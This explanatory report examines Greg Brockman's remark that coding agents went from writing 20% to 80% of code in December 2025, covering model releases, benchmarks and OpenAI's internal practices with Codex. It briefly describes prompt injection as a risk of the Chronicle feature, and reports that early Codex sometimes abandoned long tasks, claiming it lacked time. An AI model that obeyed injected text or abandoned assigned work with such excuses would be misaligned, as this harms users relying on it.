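# Greg Brockman's remark that coding agents went from writing 20% to 80% of code

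## What Brockman said, where he said it, and the terms needed to follow it

In April 2026 Greg Brockman, the president and a co-founder of OpenAI, said that AI coding tools had gone from writing 20% of code to 80% during December 2025. OpenAI makes the chatbot ChatGPT and Codex, a coding agent. A coding agent is a language model that reads files, edits code, runs commands and tests, and repeats these steps until it finishes a task. Brockman was speaking with Alfred Lin, one of the two leaders of the venture capital firm Sequoia Capital, at AI Ascent, the firm's yearly conference for startup founders and AI researchers. News outlets soon repeated the percentages, often in altered form.

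### The remark

The exchange begins just under seven minutes into the talk, according to a transcript by CEOInterviews.AI, *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026). Lin asked how founders should build when the models keep getting more capable, whether they would have to rebuild their product in two years, and whether they needed to stay out of OpenAI's way. Brockman advised them "to lean in" because the tools had become "incredibly useful." He said he thought that over the course of December, agentic coding tools (his term for coding agents) went from "writing 20% of your code to writing 80% of your code." He said the tools had gone from "kind of a sideshow" to "the main thing that you're doing."

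Brockman said "I think", so he was giving an estimate. He cited no data and did not specify a group of programmers. He also did not say what unit the percentages were measured in, so they can be read in several ways. He did not mention a year, but since he was speaking in April 2026, he must have meant December 2025. He said "your code" to the founders in the room and did not say whether he also meant OpenAI's own code.

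Most retellings dropped or changed part of the remark. The blurb to the recording, Sequoia Capital's *OpenAI's Greg Brockman* (2026), describes tools that "wrote 20% of your code last December" and write 80% of it "now," which turns a jump within one month into a rise over four. The Next Web's *OpenAI president says AI is now writing 80% of the company’s code* (2026) changed "your code" to OpenAI's code. Benzinga's *OpenAI’s Greg Brockman Says AI Went From Writing 20% To 80%* kept the single month but changed the phrase to "developer code" and dropped "I think." The length of the period matters most for explaining the change, because a jump inside December would point to something that happened that month, such as a new model release, while a rise over four months could also come from people slowly changing how they work.

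A story Brockman had told a minute earlier doesn't fit the single month well. One of his systems engineers had found no value in GPT-5 or its successors up to 5.3. Then, on a whim, the engineer gave a model the design document for a complicated optimization he had planned to assign to his team the next week, and went to bed. By morning the model had built a first version, found that it was slow, and used a profiler, a program that measures where other programs spend their time, to rework the code several times until it ran well. The model was presumably GPT-5.4, since 5.3 had been no use to him. OpenAI was still describing GPT-5.4 as recently launched at the end of March, which would put the change for this engineer in 2026.

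Brockman followed the percentages with a forecast: the same shift would reach "all computer work this year." He gave no figure for that either. In support he pointed to recent changes in Codex, which he said was turning from a tool for software engineers into one for anyone who works with a computer. (The talk contains a second 80%, which has nothing to do with code. Brockman also put the field at about 80% of the way to artificial general intelligence, meaning, roughly, AI that can do most of the work people do.)

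### The speakers and their interests

Brockman was the fourth employee of the payments company Stripe and its first chief technology officer before he helped found OpenAI in 2015. A large part of his wealth is in OpenAI. At the trial over Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, he valued his stake at nearly $30 billion (Newsday, 2026).

OpenAI sells Codex, which was growing fast when Brockman spoke. In a funding announcement dated March 31, OpenAI (2026) reported that Codex had more than 2 million weekly users, five times as many as three months earlier. At AI Ascent, Brockman described the whole business as buying, renting and building computing power and reselling it at a margin. Agents that work through the night use a lot of computing power, so founders who took his advice to lean in would buy more of what OpenAI sells.

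Lin was an executive at the shoe retailer Zappos before he became an investor. *Roelof Botha steps aside as Sequoia’s steward* (Garfinkle, 2025) reported that he and Pat Grady took over leadership of Sequoia in November 2025. Sequoia owns part of OpenAI. Sequoia Capital's company page dates the partnership to 2021 and lists Lin among the partners responsible. The firm took part in the $122 billion funding round that OpenAI closed three weeks before the talk, at a valuation of $852 billion. Neither the company page nor OpenAI's announcement gives the size of Sequoia's holding.

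The two organizations have been close for years. Lin opened the conversation by joking that Sequoia had never charged OpenAI rent. At an earlier AI Ascent, Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had told the audience that the venue was the company's first office (Sequoia Capital, *Sam Altman of OpenAI on Building the ‘Core AI Subscription’*).

Lin stood to gain if founders adopted either Codex or its rival, Claude Code. His Sequoia Capital profile, *Alfred Lin*, also lists Anthropic, which sells Claude Code and in which the firm first invested in 2026. Lin's next question was how OpenAI used Codex differently from everyone else. He did not ask Brockman where the 20% and the 80% came from. Brockman was in a good position to know how his own engineers worked, but he had good commercial reasons to describe the change as large, and nobody on the stage had much reason to press him.

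### The date of the talk

Brockman spoke on April 20, 2026, at an event in San Francisco. *AI Ascent 2026* (2026), by the host, Sequoia Capital, gives that date and an attendance of more than 150 founders and researchers. Sequoia put the recording on YouTube on Thursday, April 30, so The Next Web, citing Business Insider, reported that he spoke "on Thursday."

The talk itself supports this. Brockman mentioned Chronicle, a tool for Codex that "we just announced today." OpenAI (2026) announced Chronicle on X on April 20, and Brockman (2026) recommended it there 23 minutes later. Neowin's news report *OpenAI introduces Chronicle for Codex* (2026) reproduces OpenAI's post with the same date. Brockman also spoke of GPT-5.4 as the current model when he asked whether anyone in the room felt they were better than it at writing software. Its successor, GPT-5.5, was already out by April 30.

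The mistake in the press is easy to make because the YouTube page gives an upload date but no date for the event. Anyone working from the video, or from another outlet's report of it, would tend to take the upload date for the event date.

### One bug fix, from request to merge

A small example shows what it means for an agent to "write code." Suppose a web shop promises free delivery on orders of $50 or more but charges for delivery on orders of exactly $50. A line in the program checks whether the total is greater than 50, when it should check whether the total is 50 or greater.

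A developer might ask Codex to find out why orders of exactly $50 are wrongly charged for delivery, fix the fault and add a test. With an ordinary chatbot, the developer would have to find the faulty code, paste it into the conversation, copy the answer back and try it out. *The Shift to Agentic AI* (Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, 2026), a study of Codex users by researchers at OpenAI and three business schools, distinguishes chatbots, which mainly answer questions and instructions, from agentic tools, which take over tasks of several steps, inspecting files and running commands on the user's behalf. OpenAI first released Codex in April 2025, for software development. The name covers both the product and some models that OpenAI tuned for it.

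The agent searches the project for the delivery rule and opens the file. It writes a test, a few lines of code that place an order for $50 and check that delivery costs nothing. The test fails, which confirms the bug. The agent corrects the comparison and runs the test again, and it passes. Then it runs the project's other tests, and one fails because the shopping basket page has its own copy of the old rule, which no longer matches the corrected one. The agent corrects the copy too and reruns all the tests, and they pass.

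A language model alone only produces text. The software around it, called the *harness*, runs the commands the model writes and feeds the results back to the model for the next step. The harness also sets permissions, such as which files the agent may change and whether it may go online. Codex comes with its own harness, and people use it from a terminal (a window for typed commands), from an app or in the cloud. Brockman expected both harnesses and models to improve in the coming years.

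*Context* is the information available to a model while it works on a task. For a coding agent, this includes the request, the files it has opened and the test results. It can also include standing instructions, which many teams keep in a text file named AGENTS.md inside the repository, which holds a project's code and its history. *Harness engineering*, OpenAI's account of a product it built with Codex, describes using this file to instruct agents on how to work in the repository.

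Suppose the shop's team agreed in a meeting last week that the $50 limit applies to the price after discounts. If nobody wrote that down where the agent can find it, the agent will leave the rule as it is, with the limit applied to the price before discounts. Brockman spent most of the rest of his answer to Lin on this kind of missing information. He complained that people hold meetings without the AI and then ask it for help when "it has no information." He told the founders to make sure their AI had, at least in theory, enough information to solve the problem, and called this a one-time investment they should make now.

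Chronicle was OpenAI's attempt to fill part of the gap automatically. According to the feature's documentation, *Chronicle*, it captures the user's screen, and background agents condense the captures into notes that Codex can use later. It has no access to the microphone, so it would have missed the meeting about discounts. The feature began as an optional preview for ChatGPT Pro subscribers on Apple computers. OpenAI warns in the documentation that Chronicle stores the notes unencrypted and raises the risk of prompt injection, an attack in which an agent treats text from, say, a malicious web page as an instruction.

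At the shop, the agent submits a *pull request*, a proposed set of code changes. It contains a short description and a comparison of the old and new code, showing two corrected lines and a test of perhaps eight lines. Customers notice nothing yet because the proposed changes are separate from the code that runs the shop.

The next step is *review*. Someone other than the author, traditionally a fellow programmer, reads the changes and approves them, rejects them or asks for something different. The reviewer here was at the meeting, notices that the rule ignores discounts and sends the pull request back with a comment. The tests had all passed only because none of them included a discount. The agent changes the rule, adds the missing test and updates the pull request.

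The reviewer approves the new version, and a member of the team *merges* it, which means adding it to the team's shared codebase. It then goes out to customers with the next release. Shopifreaks' *OpenAI President Greg Brockman says agentic coding tools went from writing 20%* (2026) reports the percentages along with another point from the talk, that OpenAI wants a human to be responsible for all the code it merges.

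The agent wrote every line of this fix, but the developer asked for it, the reviewer remembered the meeting, and a person decided to merge it. A count of who wrote the code would leave out that human work.

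## The tools and models behind the change, up to December 2025

### From completing lines to taking on tasks

The AI coding tools of 2021 could not have fixed the delivery bug by themselves. OpenAI's original Codex, a model from that year that has little in common with the current product except its name, predicted how to finish the code a programmer was typing. It powered GitHub Copilot, an add-on for code editors. The programmer accepted or ignored each suggestion and did all the testing. In Sequoia Capital's 2025 podcast *OpenAI Codex Team*, Alexander Embiricos, the product lead for Codex, called this pairing and contrasted it with delegating, where the programmer gives the AI a whole task to work on alone, on its own computer.

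Anthropic released its coding agent, Claude Code, on February 24, 2025, alongside the model Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Willison (2025) noted in *Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Claude Code* that the model was the company's first reasoning model, one that works through a problem in writing before it answers. According to Latent.Space's *How GPT5 + Codex took over Agentic Coding* (2025), Anthropic had dominated coding since it released Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, and by September 2025 Claude Code accounted for about a tenth of the company's $5 billion in revenue.

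OpenAI started 2025 with the goal of having "an agentic software engineer by the end of the year," Brockman said on a podcast excerpted by Latent.Space. In April it released Codex CLI, an open-source agent for the terminal, and on May 16 it added a cloud-based agent. At the May launch, Brockman predicted that software engineering would look "fundamentally different" by the end of the year, according to McKay's *Meet Codex*.

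The cloud agent ran on codex-1, a version of OpenAI's reasoning model o3. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Codex* (2025), the agent got a copy of the user's repository in an isolated environment without internet access and took 1 to 30 minutes per task. The user could watch but not correct it while it worked. OpenAI's own engineers mostly gave it repetitive, clearly defined jobs that would have broken their concentration, such as renaming things, writing tests and refactoring (reorganizing code without changing what it does).

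Many of the first outside testers didn't find Codex very useful. Embiricos told Sequoia Capital that his colleagues got more out of it because they started many tasks at once and sometimes gave it the same task several times. At one in the morning before the launch, the team was stuck on a broken animation. An engineer pasted a description of the bug into Codex and ran it four times, and only the fourth attempt fixed it. On long tasks the model occasionally stopped before finishing, with messages such as "sorry, I don't have enough time to do this." A one-in-four success rate is useful when an attempt takes the engineer a minute, but it is too low to rely on for a full day's work.

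The next big step for Codex came on September 15, when OpenAI released GPT-5-Codex, a version of GPT-5 tuned for agentic coding. In testing, according to OpenAI's *Introducing upgrades to Codex* (2025), it worked by itself for more than seven hours on large tasks, fixing test failures as it went. It also adjusted its effort to the job. OpenAI sorted its employees' requests by the amount of text the model generated for them, including its hidden reasoning. On the lightest tenth of requests GPT-5-Codex generated 94% less than GPT-5 had, and on the heaviest tenth it spent twice as long reasoning, editing and testing. (By then one team at OpenAI had been building a product since August without writing any code by hand.)

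Latent.Space pointed out that GPT-5-Codex scored about the same as GPT-5 on SWE-bench Verified, the best-known coding test. It solved 74.5% of the tasks, while GPT-5 had solved 74.9% of a slightly smaller set. Programmers' opinion of OpenAI's tools had nevertheless improved a great deal within a month. Latent.Space attributed this to the model's ability to keep working on long tasks and finish short ones efficiently, and to Codex tools that now worked together in the terminal, the code editor and the cloud.

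### Why OpenAI was behind

In the April 2026 interview *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*, the journalist Alex Kantrowitz asked Brockman what Anthropic had seen that got it ahead in coding. Brockman answered that OpenAI had always had the best results in programming competitions but had neglected what he called the last mile of usability. He said its AI had "never seen someone's real world codebase, which is messy."

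A contest problem usually fits on a page and states exactly what the program must do. The contestant starts from an empty file, and hidden tests decide whether the answer is right. A company's codebase may contain thousands of files, some without tests and some with documentation that is years out of date. A change in one place can break another, as happened with the second copy of the shop's delivery rule. The people who maintain the code also have to be able to read what the agent adds.

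Hanson Wang, a researcher who helped train codex-1, had described the same gap a year earlier. He told Sequoia Capital that OpenAI's reasoning models could beat almost everyone at the company, including him, in programming contests, but were not very good at writing code that a team would merge. Embiricos compared those models to a brilliant graduate who has never had a job. He said training codex-1 amounted to the first three years of work experience, when a programmer learns to describe a pull request properly, match the style of the existing code and show that the changes work.

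Brockman told Kantrowitz that OpenAI got very serious about the problem around the middle of 2025. A team listed the kinds of mess its models had not encountered, then collected training data and built environments that imitated real software engineering, including its odd interruptions.

A training environment of this kind contains a codebase, the tools to work on it, a task and a way to check the result, such as a set of tests. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts the task many times, and training strengthens whatever led to the successful attempts. In an August 2025 interview that Latent.Space republished, Brockman said a model can learn sophisticated behavior from ten or a hundred tasks, but may make 10,000 attempts at a single one. The choice of tasks therefore matters a lot. A model that practices on contest problems gets better at contests, and practicing on neglected codebases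 gives it some chance of learning to cope with them.

His date for this work is probably too late. OpenAI said in May 2025 that it had trained codex-1 on real coding tasks in a variety of environments, so the work must have begun before the middle of the year. Brockman may have meant when the effort got its own team. GPT-5-Codex, which OpenAI tested on refactoring large, established codebases, shows the new emphasis. The sample task OpenAI published, from the open-source project Gitea, changed 232 files and 3,541 lines.

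By April 2026, Brockman considered OpenAI "caught up". He said that people who compared the tools directly tended to prefer Codex, but he gave no figures. He admitted that it still needed work on front ends, the parts of a program that users see.

### The releases of November and December 2025

Between November 19 and December 18, OpenAI and Anthropic released four models that programmers could use in coding agents. The table lists them after GPT-5-Codex, with their scores on three tests.

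| Released in 2025 | Model | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-Bench Pro | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| September 15 | GPT-5-Codex | 74.5% | – | – |
| November 19 | GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 77.9% | – | 58.1% |
| November 24 | Claude Opus 4.5 | 80.9% | – | – |
| December 11 | GPT-5.2 | 80.0% | 55.6% | – |
| December 18 | GPT-5.2-Codex | – | 56.4% | 64% |

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 problems from real Python projects. For each, the model receives the code and a description of the bug and has to write a fix. SWE-Bench Pro is a harder test of the same kind in four programming languages. Terminal-Bench 2.0 sets tasks done by typing commands, such as compiling a program or setting up a server. OpenAI published most of its own scores. ITPro's *Anthropic announces Claude Opus 4.5, the new AI coding frontrunner* gives the figure for Opus 4.5, and SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.2-Codex advances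 software engineering with better reasoning and context understanding* (2025) gives those for GPT-5.2-Codex.

Later models have passed these scores, but in late 2025 the leading companies were close together. The testing firm Artificial Analysis averaged three coding tests and gave GPT-5.2 and Google's Gemini 3 Pro 62 points each and Opus 4.5 60, according to *OpenAI’s Answer to Gemini 3*, a news item from DeepLearning.AI. Nothing in the table looks like a jump from 20% to 80%. The best score on SWE-bench Verified rose by about six percentage points in the ten weeks after GPT-5-Codex appeared and did not rise in December.

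The release posts describe larger changes in how long an agent could work without help. A model's context window limits how much it can take in at once, and a long coding session fills it. With *compaction*, the agent summarizes what matters when the window is nearly full, continues in an empty window with that summary, and repeats this until it finishes. Codex could already compact a session in September, but GPT-5.1-Codex-Max was the first model OpenAI had trained to do this, according to OpenAI's *Building more with GPT‑5.1‑Codex‑Max* (2025). Training helps because the model has to select what it will still need hours later, and a summary that leaves out an instruction or a failed attempt can send it in the wrong direction.

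OpenAI reported that GPT-5.1-Codex-Max had worked on tasks for more than 24 hours in internal tests. It gave no details of those tasks, as The Decoder's *OpenAI releases GPT-5.1-Codex-Max to handle engineering tasks that span twenty-four hours* pointed out, so outsiders could not judge the results or tell how typical such a run was. The model became the default in Codex on the day of its release.

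Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.5 the following Monday, according to eWeek's *Anthropic’s Claude Opus 4.5 Sets New Bar for Coding AI*. It too came with compaction, along with a setting for the model's level of effort. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 4.5* reports that at medium effort the model matched the best SWE-bench Verified score of the smaller, earlier Sonnet 4.5 while generating 76% fewer tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. In Claude Code, the model now asked questions first, then wrote a plan that the user could edit before it began work. Anthropic also lowered the price of its Opus models and raised the usage limits on its more expensive subscriptions so that subscribers could use Opus 4.5 for daily work. Early customers had called the older Opus models excellent but too expensive, so the lower price may have mattered as much as the model's capability.

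GPT-5.2 improved most at handling long texts. One test hides eight similar requests in a long conversation and asks the model to reproduce the answer to a particular one. For conversations of 128,000 to 256,000 tokens, OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2* (2025) reports scores of 29.6% for GPT-5.1 and 77% for GPT-5.2. On Toolathlon, a test of how well a model uses software tools, the score rose from 36.1% to 46.3%. On SWE-bench Verified it rose by less than four points. A developer who asked for one small fix might have noticed little difference, but a session with hundreds of commands depends heavily on the model remembering what happened earlier.

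GPT-5.2-Codex followed a week later. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.2‑Codex* (2025) promised better compaction and more reliable work on refactors and migrations (moving a codebase to a new language or framework), even when plans changed or attempts failed. Brockman did not name a model when he gave his percentages at AI Ascent, but he had referred to "5.2 in Codex" in a February 2026 post. That could mean either GPT-5.2-Codex or the general GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had said would also work well in Codex from the first day. Both came out in December, the month he named.

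### How steady improvement can feel like a jump

When Kantrowitz asked how the models had made the leap, Brockman answered, "A lot of it is about the better base models." A base model is the product of pretraining, in which a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text before reinforcement learning begins. Brockman said better pretraining makes every later stage easier, since a more capable model makes fewer mistakes when it practices and learns faster from those it makes. He added that OpenAI was working on everything at once and that no single thing explained the result. The GPT-5.2 announcement does not mention a new base model, so this part of the explanation rests on his word.

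He also thought the leap was less sudden than it felt, describing it as "slowly, slowly, slowly — all at once." He said the models had risen to 80% (of "your tasks," in this interview) from 20%, not from zero, and had kept improving with every small release since.

Some simple arithmetic shows how both can be true. The numbers are an illustration and do not come from any measurement. Suppose a task takes an agent 20 steps, such as finding a file, editing it and running a test, and a mistake at any step ruins the result. If the agent gets each step right 92% of the time, its chance of getting all 20 right is 0.92 multiplied by itself 20 times, or

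0.92²⁰ ≈ 0.19.

At 99% per step it is

0.99²⁰ ≈ 0.82.

Someone who watched the agent take a single step would have trouble telling 92% from 99%. Someone who gave it whole tasks would see it go from failing four times in five to succeeding four times in five. (I.e., the example uses 92% and 99% because they give results close to Brockman's 20% and 80%.) How much a given improvement matters depends on the length of the task:

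| Reliability per step | 5-step task | 20-step task | 100-step task |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92% | 66% | 19% | under 0.1% |
| 96% | 82% | 44% | 2% |
| 98% | 90% | 67% | 13% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.8% | 99% | 96% | 82% |

Programmers' decisions about when to delegate make the jump even sharper. Say a programmer needs two hours to do the 20-step task by hand, or half an hour to describe it to an agent and check the result. If the agent fails, the programmer still has to spend two hours doing the task. With a 19% success rate, delegating takes 2 hours and 7 minutes on average, slightly longer than doing it by hand. With an 82% success rate, it takes about 52 minutes. The break-even success rate is 25%. A programmer who knew these odds would do every such task by hand below that rate and delegate every one above it, so the share of code that agents write could rise very quickly while the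 agents improved at a steady pace.

Real agents are more complicated, because some steps are much harder than others and an agent that runs tests can notice and repair a mistake, as the one in the web shop did. An agent that catches half its mistakes in time effectively halves its error rate, so learning to check its work helps as much as learning to write better code.

A more serious difficulty is that going from 92% to 99% means making one mistake where the agent used to make eight, and nothing the companies published in late 2025 shows an improvement that large. The share of SWE-bench Verified tasks that OpenAI's general model failed to solve fell from 23.7% with GPT-5.1 to 20% with GPT-5.2. The closest figure for single steps comes from a customer quoted in Anthropic's announcement, who reported 50% to 75% fewer errors in using tools and building code with Opus 4.5. Starting from 92%,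 that would raise the reliability per step to between 96% and 98%, and the success rate on a 20-step task to between 44% and 67%. This would be enough to change what people delegate, although companies select the most favorable comments for their announcements.

*November Inflection* (Fowler, 2026) quotes the programmer Simon Willison as saying that the models improved a little at a time until they crossed "an invisible capability line" and could suddenly solve many harder coding problems.

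### Was it December?

Brockman's evidence for the change in December is a prompt he had used for years to test new models. He uses it to request a website that took him months to build by hand when he was learning to code. He told Kantrowitz that during 2025, getting the site right took about four hours and a series of prompts. In December, a model produced it from a single prompt and "did a great job."

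Going from four hours to one request is a big change, and the comparison is fairer than most anecdotes because he had used the same prompt for years. But this was one prompt, and he judged the results himself. He also said the hard part had been other people's messy codebases, which the test didn't cover because it involved building a new website with no existing code.

The best support from outside OpenAI comes from Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of the company who later ran Tesla's AI work. In October 2025 he said of AI agents that "they just don't work," according to The Decoder's *Former Tesla AI chief Andrej Karpathy now codes "mostly in English"*. He later described how his work had changed in a long post, which Peerlist's *Karpathy's Claude Code Field Notes* dates to January 26, 2026. Agents went from doing about 20% of his coding in November, when he did the rest by hand and with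 autocomplete, to 80% in December, when the rest was edits and touch-ups. He called it the biggest change to the way he worked in about two decades of programming, according to erdscribe's *Karpathy on Claude Code*, and thought agents had crossed "some kind of threshold of coherence" around December.

In February he gave an example, which gu-log's *Programming is Becoming Unrecognizable* (2026) retells. He wanted a web page that would analyze the video from his home cameras. In one long sentence, he asked an agent to log in to a small AI computer he owned, install a model that can interpret video, build the page, test everything and write a report. The agent worked for about 30 minutes on a job that would once have taken him a weekend, and it looked up and solved several problems along the way.

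Karpathy published the same percentages as Brockman almost three months before AI Ascent. Brockman may have reached his estimate independently, or he may have been repeating one already well known among programmers, so the match should not count as a second measurement. Karpathy's account does add the experience of a skeptic who was not selling Codex subscriptions.

His account also doesn't depend on OpenAI's December releases. He had mostly been using Claude, so the model behind the change was probably Opus 4.5, which came out on November 24. He has since said that he was on a break in December and had more time than usual. Martin Fowler, a well-known author on software design, places the turning point in November, mainly because of Opus 4.5 and Claude Code, and says the Christmas break then gave many busy programmers a couple of weeks to try the new models. (He also lists GPT-5.2 as a November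 release, but it came out on December 11.) Sequoia has pointed to November as well. If they are right, Brockman's December date marks when people changed their habits, after the models had changed in November.

Boris Cherny, who created Claude Code, noticed the change earlier than Karpathy. In late January, addyo's *The 80% Problem in Agentic Coding* quoted him as saying that Claude Code had written all of his code for "two+ months." He therefore switched by late November at the latest, and possibly in October, before Opus 4.5 was on sale. Anthropic's staff tested the model before its release, and few people can have known Claude Code as well as he did. Like Brockman, he had a commercial interest in the story. Addyo suspected that a reversal like Karpathy's was more common in new and personal projects than in old codebases.

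OpenAI's engineers were also using Codex before December. When OpenAI released GPT-5.1-Codex-Max on November 19, it reported that 95% of its engineers used Codex every week and that these engineers were submitting about 70% more pull requests than before they adopted it. Neither number measures how much of the code Codex wrote, and the 95% would include an engineer who asked it only one question a week. Still, the numbers make it less likely that Codex had only a minor role inside the company until the end of the year.

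Models up to GPT-5.3, including those available in December 2025, were no use to one of Brockman's own systems engineers, whose overnight optimization he described at AI Ascent. According to *OpenAI's Greg Brockman*, he told that story after someone named "writing kernels" as work that people still did better than the models. Kernels are the small, heavily tuned programs that do the calculations on AI chips, and Brockman wanted to show that the models were making big gains even in such low-level work. In his interview with Kantrowitz, he used the same engineer as his example of "all at once."

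The different dates make sense if agents became reliable enough for different kinds of work at different times. In the illustration, an agent that completes a task 82% of the time must get 96% of its steps right if the task has 5 steps, 99% if it has 20, and 99.8% if it has 100. A new website or a home camera page can tolerate small mistakes, and an agent can usually see whether it works. Optimizing a large system takes a long chain of changes and measurements, and one wrong assumption can spoil all of it. Late November or December 2025 is a reasonable date for the change in the kind of new product the founders at AI Ascent were building.

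## How OpenAI's engineers learned to direct agents, January to March 2026

In early February 2026, Brockman posted on X about how OpenAI was reorganizing its teams around agents. Some engineers had just told him that their job had changed fundamentally since December. Before then they had used Codex for unit tests, short programs that each check one small piece of code, but now it wrote essentially all of their code. He did not say how many engineers had told him this, and he admitted that others had not made the switch, presumably including the systems engineer from his AI Ascent talk.

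### The two targets for March 31

The post set two targets for the end of March. The first was that OpenAI's staff would turn to an agent before an editor or a terminal for any technical task. The second was that the default way of using agents would be one the company had explicitly evaluated as safe, but productive enough that most work needed no extra permissions.

The second target is difficult because safety and productivity conflict. An agent that has to ask before every command can do little damage, but someone must approve each request, and by the fiftieth that person has probably stopped reading them. An agent with full access to a laptop can work all night unsupervised, but it can also delete the wrong folder or send private code to a stranger. The usual compromise is a sandbox, an environment where the agent can work freely but has little access to anything outside. Thibault Sottiaux,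 the head of Codex, said in Every's *How OpenAI’s Codex Team Uses Their Coding Agent* that the Codex app runs its code in a sandbox, though he still thought its users should be able to read code. If the sandbox is too restrictive for ordinary work, people keep granting exceptions, and the safety evaluation no longer covers how they use the agent.

### Brockman's working advice

The post also included advice that OpenAI had given its staff a few weeks earlier. Each team was to appoint an "agents captain," responsible for working out how agents could fit into the team's work. Without a captain, ten engineers might each discover that the agent can't reach the test database and stop using the agent. A captain has the time to fix the problem for everyone.

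Engineers were to keep an AGENTS.md file for every project and update it whenever an agent made a mistake or struggled. An agent normally starts a new session without remembering the last one, so a correction made in conversation helps only with that task, but a line in AGENTS.md reaches every later session, including those of colleagues. At the web shop, one line explaining that the $50 limit applies after discounts would have avoided a round of review.

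Skills do the same for procedures. Brockman wanted engineers to write one for anything they got Codex to do, and to share it. Andrew Ambrosino, who works on the Codex app, had a skill that saves a finished change to the project's history and opens a draft pull request with a title and description. Sottiaux told Every that he loved using it. Ambrosino also ran skills on a schedule, so that every hour or two Codex went through his open pull requests, resolved conflicts with his colleagues' changes and repaired failed builds. Sottiaux had Codex pick a file at random several times a day and look for a subtle bug in it, and he said it found bugs he would never have found himself.

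Teams were also to list the internal tools they relied on and make them accessible to agents. If a company keeps its error reports on a web page that only employees can log into, an agent trying to fix a crash has to guess the cause or wait for someone to paste in the report. A command that fetches the reports lets the agent read them directly.

Fast tests matter because an agent runs them so often. An agent that needs 20 test runs to finish a task waits more than three hours if each run takes ten minutes, but only ten minutes if each takes 30 seconds. Brockman also asked for clean interfaces between components. An interface is the set of requests that one component accepts from the others. When components communicate only through their interfaces, an agent can safely change one without reading the rest, which saves context. If the web shop's pages had all used a single delivery component,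 its agent would have had one rule to fix instead of two.

(Another item in the post, that a human must be accountable for all merged code, concerns what happens after the agent has finished.)

### Whether OpenAI met the targets

OpenAI doesn't appear to have said publicly whether it met either target. Nearly all of its engineers had been using Codex every week since at least November, but weekly use is little evidence of which tool they turned to first.

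The best evidence on the first target comes from the company's usage data. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* (2026) reports that by December the average engineer was doing most of their work with OpenAI's products in Codex. Johnston and colleagues found that by March, Codex accounted for more than 90% of the average engineer's usage, measured in output tokens.

The timing fits the target well, but the measure doesn't quite fit, because it compares Codex with ChatGPT and leaves out work done without AI. An engineer who wrote code by hand all day and asked Codex a single question would count as 100% Codex. The figures show that engineers had largely stopped using the chatbot for work, but they don't measure how often engineers still opened an editor first. Conditions at OpenAI were also unusually favorable, since employees had no limits on AI use and the company was holding training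 sessions to get every department onto Codex.

Ambrosino came closer to describing the target when he told Every that he wrote 99% of his code with the Codex app, and Sottiaux said the same was true for him. However, both were building the app, and their team had decided not to release it unless they could use it for all of their own work. Ambrosino had also opened an editor that day for one specific job before going back to the app.

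There is less evidence about the second target. OpenAI has published figures on how many employees use Codex and how much they use it, but apparently none on how often they have to grant it extra permissions.

### A product with no handwritten code

On February 11, OpenAI published *Harness engineering*, the most detailed account of how one of its teams directed agents. Its author, Ryan Lopopolo, develops new products for Frontier, the company's platform for running agents in other businesses. He had decided not to write any code himself. He explained in Latent Space's *Extreme Harness Engineering for Token Billionaires* that agents meant for businesses ought to be able to do everything he did. If he couldn't write code, the only way to do his job was to get the agent to do it. The rule later applied to his whole team.

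The experiment began in late August 2025 with an empty repository. Codex, running on GPT-5, set up the basic structure from a few templates and wrote the first AGENTS.md. Gupta's *How PMs ship 100K lines of code at OpenAI, with Ryan Lopopolo* describes the product as a desktop application containing an agent for office work other than programming. One of its first jobs was to sort through alerts about outages. Because the product wasn't for programmers, the team had to satisfy users other than itself.

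OpenAI reported that after five months the repository held about a million lines. The team had merged roughly 1,500 pull requests, and hundreds of employees had used the product. Three engineers had done most of the work, and the team had since grown to seven. They estimated that writing the code by hand would have taken about ten times as long.

A million lines is a lot for such a young product. The blog post *Notes on "Harness Engineering"* called the numbers "astounding," but said they were hard to judge without knowing what the application was for. Lopopolo later told Gupta that about 250,000 of the lines are Markdown, a simple format for text documents, because a product made of agents contains many prompts. The total also includes tests, infrastructure and the team's internal tools, so it is a poor guide to the size of the product itself.

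The figure for pull requests is rough too. OpenAI gave an average of 3.5 per engineer per day. At that rate, three engineers would need 143 days to reach 1,500, or nearly every day of the five months, including weekends. If they worked only weekdays, they would have averaged between four and five each per day. Both calculations leave out the engineers who joined later.

### Asking what the agent lacks

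Lopopolo told Latent Space that for the first month and a half of the work, he was ten times slower than if he had written the code himself. The early models often couldn't build a whole feature, so the team broke each goal into smaller pieces, had Codex build them, and then used the pieces for the larger task.

When the agent failed, the engineers asked what it lacked and had Codex build that, rather than simply telling it to try again. Lopopolo gave Gupta an example from the first weeks. He wanted the agent to read Slack, the company's messaging service, and tell him about new outages, but Codex had no access to Slack. Copying the messages over by hand would have been much quicker, but he worked backward through what the agent needed. To read Slack, it needed a way to request passwords, which required access to the computer's password store. Before allowing that access, he wanted rules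 for handling secrets securely. Some tasks had six to eight levels of such prerequisites before the team reached something Codex could build. The process was slow, but every later feature that needed a password could use the same mechanism.

The team treated smaller mistakes the same way. Once, an alert went off because a request to another computer had no timeout, a limit on how long a program waits for a reply. Lopopolo asked Codex to add one and to change the team's reliability document to require timeouts on all such requests, so that later agents would have a rule to follow.

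Two colleagues who weren't engineers showed how much this groundwork mattered. In September, the team's product manager wrote a description of a feature that would let users teach the agent about their work, and had a working version by the end of the week without talking to the engineers. It reached users the following week. The designer mainly wanted to test how a feature for scheduling tasks should look, but Codex also had to write the underlying code, and part of the scheduler ended up in the code for the screens. The team had not yet written down its rules for where such code belonged, so it threw the change out. After that, the designer built only the visible part of a new feature, and the team watched whether anyone tried to use it.

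Tessl, a company that makes tools for coding agents, interviewed Lopopolo in June. Tessl's *OpenAI's Framework for Shipping Code at 70 PRs/Week* (2026) reports that by the time the seventh engineer arrived, new hires were making the team faster within two weeks. This is unusual, because newcomers normally take up their colleagues' time at first. One likely reason is that much of what new hires would have asked about was already in the repository, where the agents could read it.

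### A short map and a large library

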